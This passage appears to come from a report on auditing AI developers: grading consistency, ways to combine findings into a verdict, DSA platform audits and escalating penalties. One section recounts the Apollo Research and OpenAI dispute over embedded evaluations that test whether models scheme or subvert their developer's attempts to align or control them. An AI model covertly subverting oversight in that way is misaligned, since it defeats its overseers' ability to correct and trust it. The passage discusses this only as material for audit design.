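Inspectors also cited 5.07% fewer violations when a visit might run past their usual finishing time, although this effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the hour of the day. Establishments with worse records came very slightly later in the day, so inspectors were not saving easy sites for the afternoon. Each violation at the previous establishment raised the number cited at the next one by 1.51%. These figures are from a working paper. The journal version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, also reports that inspectors cite more violations after visiting an establishment with worse compliance.

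Familiarity seems to make a bigger difference. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that inspectors new to a Florida restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning inspectors. They ruled out regulatory capture, in which inspectors come to side with the businesses they inspect. Part of their explanation is that restaurants learn what their usual inspector cares about and concentrate on that. An AI developer could similarly concentrate on long conversations if its auditor always tests them.

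These studies count violations and do not test grades, but researchers in software security have tested grading directly. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has an analyst rate a flaw on eight points, such as how an attacker could reach it, and a formula converts the ratings to a score from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 CVSS users score common types of flaw. The users disagreed on several points, including whether an attack needs the victim to do something. Microsoft's severity scale for AI flaws relies on the same question, so it may be less consistent than it looks.

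Nine months later, 59 of the users scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Each user scored several flaws, so the share of individual ratings that changed may be smaller. Wunder and colleagues attributed errors more to problems in the scoring questions than to the users' experience or knowledge, which is a reason to fix a scale before retraining its users. Among the users, 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful.

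Disagreement alone doesn't show who is right. US nursing home inspections offer a better check, because federal inspectors revisit some homes soon after state inspectors. In 2008, GAO analysed 976 of these revisits from fiscal years 2002 to 2007. State inspectors had missed at least one deficiency involving actual harm or immediate jeopardy in about 15% of them, and at least one with the potential for more than minimal harm in about 70%. The revisited homes were not a representative sample, so these rates may not hold for all inspections.

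State inspectors also sometimes saw a problem but graded it too low. Including those cases raised the share of revisits that found understated serious problems from 15% to only 16%, though the true figure may be higher because CMS did not require its staff to record them. Still, most of the known understatement came from problems that inspectors never cited. Auditors who test their consistency only on written cases would not detect such omissions, because two people can agree on every grade and both overlook the worst problem.

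*GAO looks into why nursing home evals are flawed* (2010) reports that GAO later attributed the missed problems to poor inspection methods, staff shortages, inexperience and outside pressure, including from the industry. After GAO's 2008 recommendation, CMS began recording cases in which a grade was too low. In 2010, GAO saw some improvement but could not tell whether it would last.

### How well people and AI models agree on AI safety

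Several studies from 2026 measured how much raters agreed about the safety of prompts and model responses. An audit finding is more complicated than a single response, so auditors may agree less than these raters did.

People agree fairly well when they check a response against one specific rule, but less well when they judge severity. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people checking responses against a specific rule reached a kappa of 0.76. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, raters scored 0.63 on whether a prompt was harmful but only 0.43 to 0.56 on aspects of severity, using an agreement measure that researchers interpret much like kappa. The four raters' median harm scores ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. They mainly differed on where each level began, which clearer definitions could fix.

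Clearer definitions would help less with the disagreement reported in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists with similar training used the same rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal.

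In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings, but they gave different weight to immediate safety, keeping the person engaged and cultural context. An average of their scores could be a grade none of them would defend. If AI auditors disagree in this way over a grave finding, the report should give both grades and the reason for the disagreement.

AI graders are faster, but they also disagree. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), agreement (kappa) between pairs of automated safety judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Some AI graders do well on narrow questions. In *EUDAIMONIA*, agreement between the AI judge and people was 0.71, close to the 0.76 between people.

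The direction of a grader's errors also matters, because understating harm is more dangerous than overstating it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), an AI judge erred about equally in both directions, understating a high potential for harm in 4.5% of 1,350 comparisons with clinicians and overstating it in 3.9%. But in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on a set of 50 responses, and combining more judges did not make the results more valid. Several AI models may agree only because they share a bias.

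Graders can also disagree because they saw different evidence. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI auditor that grades faults in AI tests as major or minor. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings and at least partly confirmed 91%. The auditor found more major faults when it could also read records of models attempting the tests. On average, only 53% of the major faults it found with the records had also been graded major without them. A consistency test should therefore give every grader the same evidence.

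### Whether higher grades mean more harm

A program that grades by fixed rules passes the consistency test automatically. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) presents a program that looks for code that hides its own failures. In a scan of 1,643 files, it raised 4,120 findings, and 11 of its 13 automated checks always gave the same severity. The program's own rules assigned those severities, so the pattern is not evidence that each type of failure has consistent consequences, although Parris interprets it that way. For example, the program grades code that reports success after failing to save data as High, whether the code lost a prescription or a test message. Because the grade is tied to the check, a person has to look at the circumstances of each case, as Parris also advises.

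Testing whether grades predict harm requires a record of what happened afterwards. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah linked FDA inspections of medical device plants to later product recalls over seven years. The online appendix lists 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls. One of its models accounts for the number of products and earlier recalls. In that model, compared with plants rated Official Action Indicated, the recall rate was about 24% lower for plants rated Voluntary Action Indicated and about 34% lower for those rated No Action Indicated.

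The classes therefore ranked plants in the right order, though plants in the best class still had about two thirds the recall rate of plants in the worst. This gap may understate how well investigators spot danger, because being placed in the worst class can lead to regulatory action that prevents recalls. The gap could also overstate how well they spot danger if that action prompts some recalls.

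The classes became unreliable predictors as the same investigator kept returning to a plant. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the recall rate was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third, whatever the class. In the appendix, the recall rate rose with consecutive visits by the same investigator but fell with return visits made after someone else had inspected the plant. A plant's previous class did not predict how often an investigator returned, so the FDA does not seem to have been sending the same people back to its worst plants.

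AI has no comparable record. The closest test uses a list of security risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security organisation. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compares how experts ranked the risks with how they ranked in a large collection of incidents. The weighted kappa was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), so the two rankings may agree no better than chance. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked twelfth in the incidents. They ranked misinformation thirteenth, but it ranked second in the incidents. The experts may still be right about severity, because a common harm can be mild and people don't report every incident.

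An auditor who wants to test AI grades must also allow for repairs, because a finding that is fixed sooner has less time to cause incidents. Suppose a developer fixes ten High findings after a month each and leaves 50 Low findings open for a year. The High findings lead to two incidents and the Low ones to six. Each High finding therefore caused an average of 0.2 incidents per month open, and each Low finding 0.01. For the failing filter, the auditor could search the developer's logs for customers who used the same trick before the repair.

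This will not work for Critical findings if the deaths they could cause are very rare. In that case, auditors can only test parts of the path to harm, for example by checking whether a second team can turn the model's answers into a working attack.

### Finding the fault and fixing it

Each way in which grading fails leaves a different trace:

| Problem | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| A definition is unclear | Auditors who grade the same cases split between the same two levels |
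| One auditor is harsher than the rest | The auditor ranks cases like everyone else but grades them a level higher |
| Auditors hold different views of harm | Disagreement survives training and is worst on the gravest cases |
| Fatigue, or carry-over from the last audit | Results vary with the time of day or with the previous developer |
| Familiarity | A new auditor finds more than the returning one did |
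| Understated severity | Second auditors add serious findings or raise grades more often than they do the reverse |
| The grade belongs to the check | A check gives the same grade in every circumstance |
| Grades do not track harm | Low findings cause as many incidents per month open as High ones |

The first remedy to try is a set of anchored examples, which are past or invented findings with an agreed grade and the reasons for it. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested a thorough version at Cisco, writing long rules for three categories of harmful content, with worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. Pairs of AI models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations when they used one-paragraph definitions, while frontier models using the long rules disagreed on fewer than 3. These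 were yes-or-no labels, so severity grades may improve less.

People gained less from the long rules. On non-violent crime, three people who had read them were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three AI models. Berlin and Swanda argue that people cannot keep such long rules in mind. Many may not read them at all, since 30% of the CVSS users had never read the documentation. *Are inspectors’ assessments reliable?*, a study of English hospital inspections, notes that a few broad standards may be more reliable than many detailed ones. Human auditors probably need a short scale and a dozen examples near the boundaries between levels.

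Reminders can help auditors notice problems they would otherwise overlook. Lee and Jin's *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* found that Florida's restaurant inspectors detected 11% more violations after the state gave them a handheld device that listed about 1,000 possible ones.

The second remedy is to have two people grade each serious finding from the same evidence, without seeing each other's grade. They should record both grades before discussing them, because grades settled in discussion always agree and would make kappa meaningless. The disputed cases should stay in the results. In *DisaBench*, 17.5% of the responses on which two raters agreed were harmful, compared with 23.6% of all responses once a fifth rater had decided the disputed ones. If one of the graders is an AI model, the other should be a person or at least a model from another company.

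Two graders on the same team may overlook the same problems, so someone who did not take part in the audit should review the grades. In *Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures*, a study of eight public pharmacies in Uganda, local district inspectors made the same certification decision as a reference inspector at only three pharmacies (kappa −0.25). They certified four that should have failed, each because of one critical item. Central inspectors matched the reference at all eight. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a reviewer with little time could start with favourable results that depend on a single judgement.

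A reviewer who only reads the file cannot find what the auditor missed. Some audits therefore need a second team to test the system again, just as federal inspectors re-inspect nursing homes. CMS requires those repeat inspections within 30 working days, so that conditions have little time to change. For an AI audit, the second team would need to test the model before the developer replaces it, or test a preserved copy.

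The fourth remedy, rotating auditors, addresses familiarity. The recall data suggest that using a different auditor for every second audit may be enough, which is useful in a field with few auditors. The previous auditor should hand over test methods as well as findings, so that the new one does not miss a known weakness. Readers should expect more findings after a change of auditor and not assume that the developer has become worse.

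Audit firms can publish how often each auditor uses each grade, which can reveal inconsistent grading. In 2005, the US Government Accountability Office reported that nursing home inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 6% of homes in one state and about 54% in another. Homes may differ between states, but federal inspectors who revisited homes also found that some state inspectors were missing serious problems.

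An auditor can look lenient by chance when the number of findings is small. Suppose auditors grade 20% of findings High on average, and one auditor grades only 3 of 40 High. Chance alone would produce a count that low about 3% of the time for any one auditor, but about 25% of the time for at least one in a group of ten. The auditor may also have had safer clients. Before anyone accuses the auditor of leniency, a colleague should regrade a sample of the 40 findings without seeing the original grades. This is especially useful if the developers pay the auditor, who then has a reason to grade leniently.

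## Turning many findings into one overall conclusion

A board that receives fourteen graded findings will still ask whether the developer passed. To answer, the auditor needs a rule for combining the grades into one verdict, and two reasonable rules can give opposite verdicts on the same findings. Starting in 2028, auditors in Illinois will face this problem when they report whether a developer substantially complied or deviated materially.

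### Four rules applied to the same findings

Suppose an auditor examines three developers, each of which made 40 promises in its safety framework. Each finding concerns a different promise. Developer A is the invented company with the failing filter (High), the unread weekend alerts (Moderate) and the outdated phone number (Low).

| Developer | High | Moderate | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
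| A | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 30 | 32 |

The auditor could use any of these rules:

- **Worst finding:** a developer fails if it has a High or Critical finding.
- **Count:** a developer fails if it has more than five findings graded Moderate or above.
- **Weighted score:** a Low finding is worth 1 point, Moderate 3, High 10 and Critical 30, and a developer fails at 30 points.
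- **Separate conclusions:** the auditor gives no verdict on the company, but judges each promise. The conclusion is negative if the finding is Moderate or above, positive with comments if it is Low, and positive if there is no finding.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst finding | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Count | Pass (4) | Fail (9) | Pass (2) |
| Weighted score | Pass (29) | Fail (31) | Fail (36) |
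| Separate conclusions | 4 negative, 10 with comments, 26 positive | 9 negative, 4 with comments, 27 positive | 2 negative, 30 with comments, 8 positive |

Each developer passes under at least one rule and fails under another. The cut-offs are invented, and small changes to them would alter the results. If a High finding were worth 12 points, for example, Developer A would score 31 and fail.

The rules also give developers different reasons to act. Under the worst-finding rule, Developer A could fix its other thirteen findings and still fail. It therefore has a strong reason to repair the filter, but also to argue that the filter problem should be rated Moderate, which takes less work than repairing it. Developer B passes whether or not it fixes anything.

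Under the count rule, Developer B could pass by fixing four Moderate findings. It could also persuade the auditor that five of the nine share a cause and should count as one finding, which would bring the count down to five. They may well share a cause, but a cause that produced five failures may be more serious than any one of them, so the auditor should regrade a merged finding before counting it.

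A weighted score is the easiest method to exploit. Developer B needs to lose only two points, so it can correct two wrong phone numbers and leave all nine Moderate findings alone. Ten Low findings also count the same as one High finding, which makes little sense when the High finding could lead to deaths. Giving High findings far more points would solve this, but the score would then work much like the worst-finding rule.

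An audit that gives separate conclusions has no overall verdict to argue over, but companies can still quote a percentage. Developer A could advertise that 90% of its promises had no negative conclusion. If it added 60 easy promises to its framework, the figure would rise to 96% even if the filter stayed the same.

None of these rules accounts for findings that make each other worse, as the weak filter and the unread alerts do. The auditor has to consider such links before applying a rule, as PIC/S drug inspectors do when they combine related deficiencies. Here the combined rating stays at High, because an attacker would still need expertise to make the code work.

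A repeat finding can be enough to make a company fail. If Developer A repaired the filter before its second audit but let the weekend reviews lapse again, the alerts finding would rise to High as a repeat, and that alone would fail the company under the worst-finding rule. This is defensible, since the verdict is about the company and its fix for the weekend reviews did not last, but the auditor should explain that the company failed because of a repeat finding.

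### Certificates and major nonconformities

Certification bodies use a version of the worst-finding rule. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for organisations that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. A certifier may not grant a certificate until the company has corrected every major nonconformity and its cause, and the certifier has verified the correction. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only needs to accept the company's plan to correct it.

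A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. Several minor nonconformities about the same requirement can together count as a major one if they reveal a systemic failure. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision.

The rule that any major nonconformity blocks certification can lead to a very different conclusion from a percentage score. Surve and colleagues describe a fictional robot maker that met 90% of the requirements but had seven major nonconformities, each of which would block a certificate. The certifier's conclusion is more useful than the percentage here, because the company did not monitor its AI models in service.

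The rule gives a company a strong incentive to have a nonconformity graded minor, because a minor one requires only a plan to correct it, while a major one requires a verified repair. A customer who sees only the certificate also cannot tell whether the company had no major nonconformities or corrected seven of them the week before it was issued.

### Financial audit opinions

Financial auditors give an unqualified opinion if a company's accounts are fair in all material respects. An error is material if it could influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. If there is a material problem, the opinion depends on whether the auditor found an error or could not get enough evidence, and on whether the problem is pervasive, which roughly means it affects the accounts as a whole.

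| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified audit opinions, an auditor who lacks evidence cannot give an unqualified opinion if the undetected errors could be material. If managers restrict the audit after it has begun and refuse to lift the restriction, the auditor must inform those who oversee them. If the possible effects of the undetected errors are also pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practical and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion, which means declining to give one.

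These categories apply to AI fairly well. Developer A would get a qualified opinion if its other safeguards worked, and an adverse one if it had falsified its safety tests throughout. If it had not let the auditor test any safeguards, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion.

AI auditors cannot add up their findings and compare the total with a limit, as financial auditors can with errors in dollars, because findings such as a failing filter and a wrong phone number have no common unit. An AI auditor who calls a finding "material" is making a judgement about harm and should give the reasons for it.

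### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced two published rounds of audits that give a separate conclusion for each obligation. The Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire and pay an independent auditor every year. Auditors check, among other things, how a company handles illegal content, labels advertising and assesses the risks its service poses to society. According to the European Commission, they must reach a conclusion on each obligation and then give an overall opinion on whether the company complies with the Act. Each conclusion and the overall opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative.

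*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) points out that auditors must also check any voluntary commitments a platform has made under the law's codes of conduct. This check resembles an AI audit, in which the developer's own promises are the standard.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the fullest count of results. KPMG is one of the Big Four accounting firms, which carried out most of the first-round audits.

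| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The 84% figure for the first round corresponds to 16 platforms, but Compact's *From regulation to reality* classes 18 of the 19 reports as negative because it counts qualified opinions as well as adverse ones. The number of platforms with at least one negative conclusion on an obligation was also 18.

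The share of negative conclusions on single obligations almost halved between the rounds, but the share of negative overall opinions barely moved. We would expect this if one negative conclusion is usually enough to make the overall opinion negative. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 11% chance of failing each one has a 99.7% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.89⁵⁰). If the chance of failing each one drops to 6%, the chance of failing at least one is still 95%. Real failures are not independent, but the longer the list of obligations, the less a platform's overall opinion reflects its progress.

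Auditors did not apply even this rule consistently. In the second round, X had no negative conclusions on individual obligations, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open European Commission investigations. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram cited the same reason for giving no overall opinion. A reader comparing the three results would conclude that X had done worst, but the results differed because the auditors treated open investigations differently.

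The percentages also depend on how finely an auditor divides the law. Wikipedia was the only platform with no negative conclusions in the first round, but it had the highest share of them in the second. Its auditor had judged whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each judgement to every obligation in the article, so one negative judgement could count several times. Wikipedia's compliance may have worsened, but the percentage alone is weak evidence of that.

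Separate conclusions were most useful for finding problems that platforms shared. In the second round, 43% of reports had a negative conclusion on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. A regulator could act on that figure, but could do little if it knew only that 19 platforms had failed overall.

### What followed the negative conclusions

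An auditor whose opinion is not positive must recommend specific measures. The platform then has a month to adopt an implementation report explaining what it has done and why it rejected any recommendations. Some replies are short, such as X's (2025) on its duty to inform users about out-of-court dispute settlement. The auditor had rated X "positive with comments" on that duty, and X answered that the auditor had not recommended any measures.

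X also changed auditors. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, was more critical than other auditors, including on matters the Commission was investigating. X then hired BDO, and its next audit had no negative conclusions on individual obligations. X may have improved, or BDO may have been more lenient, and readers cannot tell which from the published conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms that would stop AI companies from shopping for favourable auditors. At a minimum, a new auditor should explain why each earlier negative conclusion has changed.

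It is hard to tell whether the audits led to any enforcement. KPMG counts 58 Commission requests for information and 15 investigations that followed from them. Three had ended by the time of its analysis, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. KPMG traces these cases to the Commission's own requests, so the numbers do not show that a negative audit conclusion prompted any of them.

Another weakness was that the audits left out many obligations. Deloitte found that an average of 109 per platform were out of scope in the first round. Some may not have applied, as rules for marketplaces do not apply to a search engine. But Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, considers some of the gaps illegitimate and criticises auditors for reluctance to interpret the law or properly assess risks to society. The first-round report published by X (2024) leaves out every obligation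 for which the auditor had too little evidence to give any assurance. In the second round, KPMG reported such cases as "unable to conclude", which at least keeps them visible.

### The dispute between Apollo Research and OpenAI

A disagreement that became public in December 2026 shows how much a verdict can depend on what the auditor was allowed to examine. Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, that is, covertly work against their developers. In September, it argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" that month.

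On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that OpenAI wanted Apollo to assess, in two stages. They concern subversion, in which a model undermines its developer's attempts to align or control it:

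- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and records of behaviour its monitors had flagged, and to researchers who could explain them.

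Apollo and OpenAI disagree about what this meant. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reported on 5 December that the talks were continuing.

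The disagreement may partly be about timing, since Chen referred to initial access and Meinke to the full scope. OpenAI could intend to widen access in the second stage, but the access it announced for the first stage already sounds broader than part of one model's training. Researchers at Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

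Suppose Meinke's description is accurate, the access never widens, and Apollo finds nothing wrong in the part it sees. This is what Apollo could then conclude:

| Claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Training gave no incentive for subversion | Positive for one part of one model's training; otherwise unable to assess |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Unable to assess |
| No attempts during internal use | Unable to assess |
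| The reasoning would be detectable | Unable to assess |

With no findings, OpenAI would pass under the worst-finding rule, the count rule and the weighted score, just as it would if Apollo had examined everything and found nothing. These three rules reward a company for restricting an audit, because an auditor can't raise findings about things it never saw. Percentages have the same flaw if they leave out what the auditor could not assess. If the auditor reaches one positive conclusion and can't assess three other matters, the company scores 100% when those three are left out and 25% when they are counted. Even 25% would overstate a conclusion about part of one model's training.

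Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a whole system or company from one part. Auditors should therefore treat "unable to assess" as a separate conclusion and never count it as a pass.

A gap in the evidence should not count as a failure either. Time can run out, evidence may no longer exist, or an open investigation may prevent a conclusion, as with Facebook and Instagram. If every gap counted against the company, an auditor could also threaten a bad verdict to get access that the contract did not include. Chen's complaint about pressure during negotiations has some merit in general, although Apollo also had a duty to its readers. The auditor and the company can avoid much of this by agreeing before the audit what evidence each claim requires, because a company's refusal to provide agreed evidence then counts as a finding.

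The OpenAI pilots offer some good models for reporting an assessment's limits. Apollo may publish the questions it could not assess. It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce goes further on access. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will report which additional access it requested, whether OpenAI approved it, and how the answer affected its conclusions.

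Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. The public report should give those models a label such as "assessed, result withheld". If it left them out, readers could not tell whether Transluce had failed to get access or had found something serious.

Critics also object to limits on which employees auditors can speak to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that employees "tell you what you're missing". Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. A restriction like this affects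 more than one claim, because the auditor may never learn which records to request. The report should state it beside the overall conclusion, where readers will see it.

### A rule for AI audits

An AI auditor could combine the most useful parts of these systems as follows:

1. Merge findings that have a common cause, check how the others interact, and regrade where necessary.
2. For each promise or legal requirement, conclude "positive", "positive with comments", "negative" or "unable to assess", and give the reason.
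3. Make the overall conclusion unfavourable if any High or Critical finding is open, or if there are more Moderate findings than a limit set before the audit.
4. If neither applies, but the auditor could not assess a safeguard against deaths or comparable harm, give no overall conclusion.
5. Otherwise, make the overall conclusion favourable and list the exceptions beside it.

Step 3 comes before step 4 because, if missing evidence were considered first, a developer with a failing filter could avoid an unfavourable conclusion by withholding records of another safeguard.

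With a limit of five Moderate findings, Developers A and B would get unfavourable conclusions. Developer C would get a favourable one, with two Moderate and 30 Low findings listed as exceptions. If C had refused to let the auditor test its biological weapons filter, it would get no overall conclusion.

Under this rule, most developers might fail their first audits, as most platforms did under the DSA. If nearly every developer fails, the overall conclusion does not help customers choose between them, and developers may stop trying to improve it. Making an unfavourable conclusion harder to reach would fix that, but a developer could then pass while a path to mass harm remained open. It is better to keep the rule and also publish the conclusion on each promise, so that a developer that goes from nine negative conclusions to two can show its progress.

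The overall conclusion also needs conditions under which it expires. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit results state the assumptions behind them and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Developer C's favourable conclusion, for example, would lapse if the company removed or replaced the tested filter.

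## Attaching consequences to each grade

An unfavourable conclusion or a High grade can force a developer to act only if someone has decided beforehand what follows from each result and has the power to enforce it. In AI, the developer holds most of that power.

### Who can impose a consequence today

| Consequence | Who can impose it in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A correction plan with dates | The developer's managers or board; a certifier, as a condition of granting or keeping a certificate |
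| More frequent audits | The developer, through its contract with the auditor; a certifier, for companies it has certified |
| A report to the board | The developer's managers; the auditor, if its contract gives it access to the board |
| A report to a regulator | The developer; the auditor, if its contract allows this |
| Disclosure to the public | The developer; the auditor, within the limits of its contract. Illinois will require a summary and a redacted report from 2028. |
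| Limits on the use of a model | The developer; in the EU, the European Commission |
| A pause in release | The developer |
| Loss of a certificate | The certifier |

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. An auditor's grade does not automatically trigger either power. In the United States, the September accord came with no announced means of enforcement.

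Certifiers have limited power over AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from the certifier Schellman, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. A company that lost its certificate would be embarrassed and might lose some customers, but it could go on releasing models.

For now, most consequences will bind a developer only if it has accepted them in its safety framework or its contract with the auditor. It should accept them before the audit starts, because afterwards the people negotiating a consequence will know which release it would delay.

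### Why consequences should rise in steps

The economist George Stigler argued in 1970 that penalties must rise with the severity of the offence, because a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal five thousand. The same problem would arise if any finding, even a Low one, stopped an AI developer's next release. A developer with a failing filter and a wrong phone number in its emergency plan could make the expensive fix to the filter and still have its release stopped because of the phone number. The rule would give it no reason to fix the worse problem first.

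In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should start with persuasion, which is cheap and keeps the company cooperative, and move to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence only if the company does not respond. They drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. Persuasion works much better when the company knows that the regulator can go further. US audits of AI developers currently have very few consequences beyond persuasion.

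In 1988, Winston Harrington modeled why companies mostly obeyed pollution rules even though regulators rarely inspected or fined them. In his model, the regulator sorts companies by their record into a good group and a bad group. It seldom inspects the good group, and it punishes a violation there only by moving the company to the bad group, where inspections are frequent and fines are heavy. A company can return by complying. Companies in the good group therefore have more to lose than one small fine, and the regulator can concentrate its inspectors on the bad group.

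A hypothetical example shows why escalation can achieve more with the same penalties. An audit finds a weakness that the developer did not know about and that costs $3 million to repair. A second audit follows a year later.

| | Penalty at first audit | Penalty at second audit if not repaired | Cost of ignoring it | Cost of repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalties | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million | $5 million |
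| Escalating penalties | Warning only | $4 million | $4 million | $3 million |

Ignoring the problem costs $4 million either way, but repairing it is cheaper only under the escalating penalties. In that case, the developer repairs the weakness and pays no penalty.

Under flat penalties, a developer that already knew about the weakness would have had a good reason to repair it before the first audit, because repairing it would cost $3 million and leaving it would cost $4 million. Under escalating penalties, however, the developer can wait for the warning and lose nothing. This delay may be tolerable for an unread alert, but not for a failure that could kill people, so Critical findings should have a serious consequence the first time.

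### Evidence from pollution control

The US Environmental Protection Agency escalates in roughly this way, with high fines for repeat offenders and a formal label, "high priority violator". Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much the escalation achieves. They modelled plants that decide when to invest in cleaner equipment and a regulator that responds to each plant's record. The sample covered 107,705 plants, according to Figueiredo, in *Are dynamic fines effective in reducing the damage caused by pollution?*

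They then simulated enforcement without escalation. With fines held constant, the damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To keep the damage constant, fines would have to rise by 519%, to about six times their level. These estimates come from a simulation, not an experiment, so their accuracy depends on how well it models plants' decisions.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on a related question, whether inspectors should choose where to go. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on a sample of 960 industrial plants (J-PAL, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The regulator doubled the inspection rate at some of the plants, and the researchers required it to assign the extra inspections at random. The plants with more inspections complied only slightly better.

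In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants given extra inspections were more than twice as likely to be cited for violations. But the random visits often went to plants that were not very dirty, and the regulator reserved its costly penalties mostly for extreme polluters. They estimated that the average inspection in this group therefore cost plants only about half as much as one elsewhere.

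When the regulator could choose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times a year. In simulations, the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though Duflo and colleagues found that it had poor information about the plants.

The Gujarat study supports letting inspectors decide where to look, but it does not show that they should also choose the penalty for what they find. AI auditors can be free to return more often to a developer whose safeguards keep failing, while a published rule sets what happens after each grade. The study also suggests that doubling the number of audits will not help much if the extra findings have no serious consequences for the developer.

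### The nuclear regulator's table

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has such a rule. Its Action Matrix links the colours of findings to how closely it oversees a plant. The colours of performance indicators, which operators report every quarter, count too. The NRC sorts these inputs into broad areas of performance and then into smaller "cornerstones", such as the systems that limit an accident. A cornerstone counts as degraded if it has one yellow input or at least three white ones. This is the 2024 edition, slightly simplified:

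| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All inputs are green | Routine inspections; the operator corrects its own problems |
| 2 | One or two white inputs in a broad area | The operator investigates the cause, and the NRC inspects its investigation |
| 3 | One degraded cornerstone, or three white inputs in a broad area | The operator also looks for causes the problems share; a wider inspection and normally a public meeting |
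| 4 | One red input, several yellow ones, or several or repeated degraded cornerstones | An outside assessment of safety culture, a meeting with the commissioners, and a letter listing what the operator must do to leave the column; possibly a shutdown order |
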